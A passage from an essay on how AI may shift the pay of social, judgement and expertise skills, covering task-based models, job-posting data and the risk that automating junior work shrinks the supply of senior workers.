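A lawyer hired mainly for careful reviewing loses, while a colleague in the same job who reviews poorly but is good with clients gains. This is why Freund and Mann find the largest gains and the largest losses among people who stay in highly exposed occupations.

To put numbers into the model, they sorted about 19,000 O*NET task descriptions into 38 groups and had a language model write time diaries showing how long workers in each occupation spend on each group. They inferred people's skills from the jobs and pay of NLSY79 members. They then assumed that AI automates the share of each task group that earlier researchers had rated as fully automatable, which is highest for information processing. In this scenario, the returns to social skill and skilled manual work rise,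 while the return to analytical skill falls. Low earners gain slightly more than high earners.

When Freund and Mann feed in how jobs changed around 2000, the model reproduces the past rise in the return to social skill, which supports it. But its forecast depends largely on which tasks they assume AI will automate. Freund and Mann call it an "if-then" analysis and show that automating other tasks would change pay differently. If AI took over a large share of persuading and customer service, which the experiments on AI's own social abilities make plausible, the model would predict lower pay for the people who are best at those tasks.

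Every firm in the model also employs just one worker, so social skill is only the ability to do social tasks. The model leaves out the benefit of social skill to teamwork, which Deming emphasises. The Procter & Gamble results suggest that AI may be reducing that benefit. Workers' skills are also fixed for life, so an analyst can't learn to deal with clients.

### Forecasts that favour judgement

Other forecasts expect AI to produce plenty of options and people to be paid for choosing between them. *How not to lose your job to AI*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, offers a speculative version of this forecast, in which entry-level white-collar jobs struggle and a larger class of managers oversees AI agents. Its main advice is to learn to use AI to solve real problems.

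The Procter & Gamble experiment gives this view some support. AI improved people's solutions mainly by giving them better ideas to start from, rather than by making them better at choosing among ideas. The European job advertisements are also consistent with it, since demand for judgement held steady in occupations exposed to AI while demand for social skill fell.

However, the tool in the experiment was built on GPT-4, and although it was little help in choosing ideas, later AI may be a great help. The forecast assumes that people will stay better than AI at choosing, or that somebody will always have to answer for the choice. The second assumption is safer because it depends on law and custom as well as on what AI can do. But a person who signs off an AI's decisions without improving them might not be paid much.

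### Forecasts that favour expertise

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) predicts that AI will favour experienced workers. It argues that AI lets anyone reach a decent minimum standard on tasks that rely on written knowledge, whatever their own skill. On tasks that rely on tacit knowledge, the minimum is lower, and good work also requires a level of skill that only senior people have. The paper reports that entry-level postings on the job site Indeed were 7.5 per cent lower in May 2026 than a year earlier, while senior postings were 14.7 per cent higher. These figures are weak evidence for the theory, because employers may also favour experience for reasons unrelated to AI.

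On this view, the skill that pays could be technical or social. An engineer may know from experience which part of an old machine will fail, and a salesman may know which customer needs a phone call before bad news arrives by email. This advantage would shrink if firms recorded more of what their experts do.

Workers can also lose the skill that makes AI useful to them. *The Capability Transfer* describes a model in which heavier use of AI raises a worker's output now but erodes the worker's own skill. An accountant who lets AI prepare every set of accounts may lose the ability to spot its mistakes. The same source describes a 2026 model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which AI replaces so much of the effort of learning that general knowledge disappears from society, even though everyone gets good personal advice.

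### Where would senior workers come from?

Junior jobs matter for social skills because they often lead to management. If AI does the junior work, fewer people may learn enough to do the senior work. Suppose a profession has 30,000 senior members, and each year 1,500 retire and are replaced by juniors with ten years' experience. If firms halve junior hiring now, the number of senior members stays the same for ten years, then falls by 750 a year. Hiring more juniors at that point would take another ten years to help.

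A single firm has little reason to prevent this, because the juniors it pays to train can take what they learn to a competitor. Each firm would therefore rather hire experienced people whom others have trained.

Economists disagree about whether a shortage would follow, because they make different assumptions about how people acquire senior skills. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) sets out the differences:

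- In a 2025 model by Ide and Talamàs, people have a fixed amount of knowledge, and firms only decide how to use it. Automating junior tasks doesn't reduce the future supply of able people.
- In a 2000 model by Garicano, people pay to acquire knowledge separately from junior work. Automating routine problems may even give them more reason to learn how to handle the difficult ones.
- In recent models of apprenticeship and learning by doing, people become good at senior work by doing junior work first. Automating the junior work leads to a delayed fall in the number of capable seniors.

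Medical students already learn partly from simulated patients, which is closer to Garicano's assumption. It is harder to see how someone could learn to run a team that is behind schedule without having been in one. The learning-by-doing models therefore seem the most plausible for social skills. No data can confirm this yet, because junior hiring in exposed occupations has been falling for only a few years and any shortage would show up in the 2030s. *Execution and Evaluation* suggests that the quality of the people trained will be a better test than the number, because firms could keep hiring juniors while AI does the work they used to learn from.

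### No lasting advantage

It is also possible that no human skill will keep its value for long. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sorts the leading views on AI and jobs into three loose groups and traces their disagreements to different core assumptions. The unknowns include how well firms and workers can adapt and how much the best models will cost.

The pessimistic argument extends Autor, Levy and Murnane's reasoning about routine work, in which pay follows the price of the computing that could replace the worker. If AI could do everything a manager does for £2 an hour, few firms would pay a person much more, whether the manager's strength was persuasion, judgement or experience. The exceptions would be jobs in which customers demand a human or the law requires one.

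This requires AI to match people at every task, including physical ones, which would take much better robots. It also requires computing power to be plentiful. If computing power stayed scarce, firms would use it where AI's lead over people was largest and leave the rest to people, as in Ricardo's theory of trade. People would then still have work, but it might not pay well.
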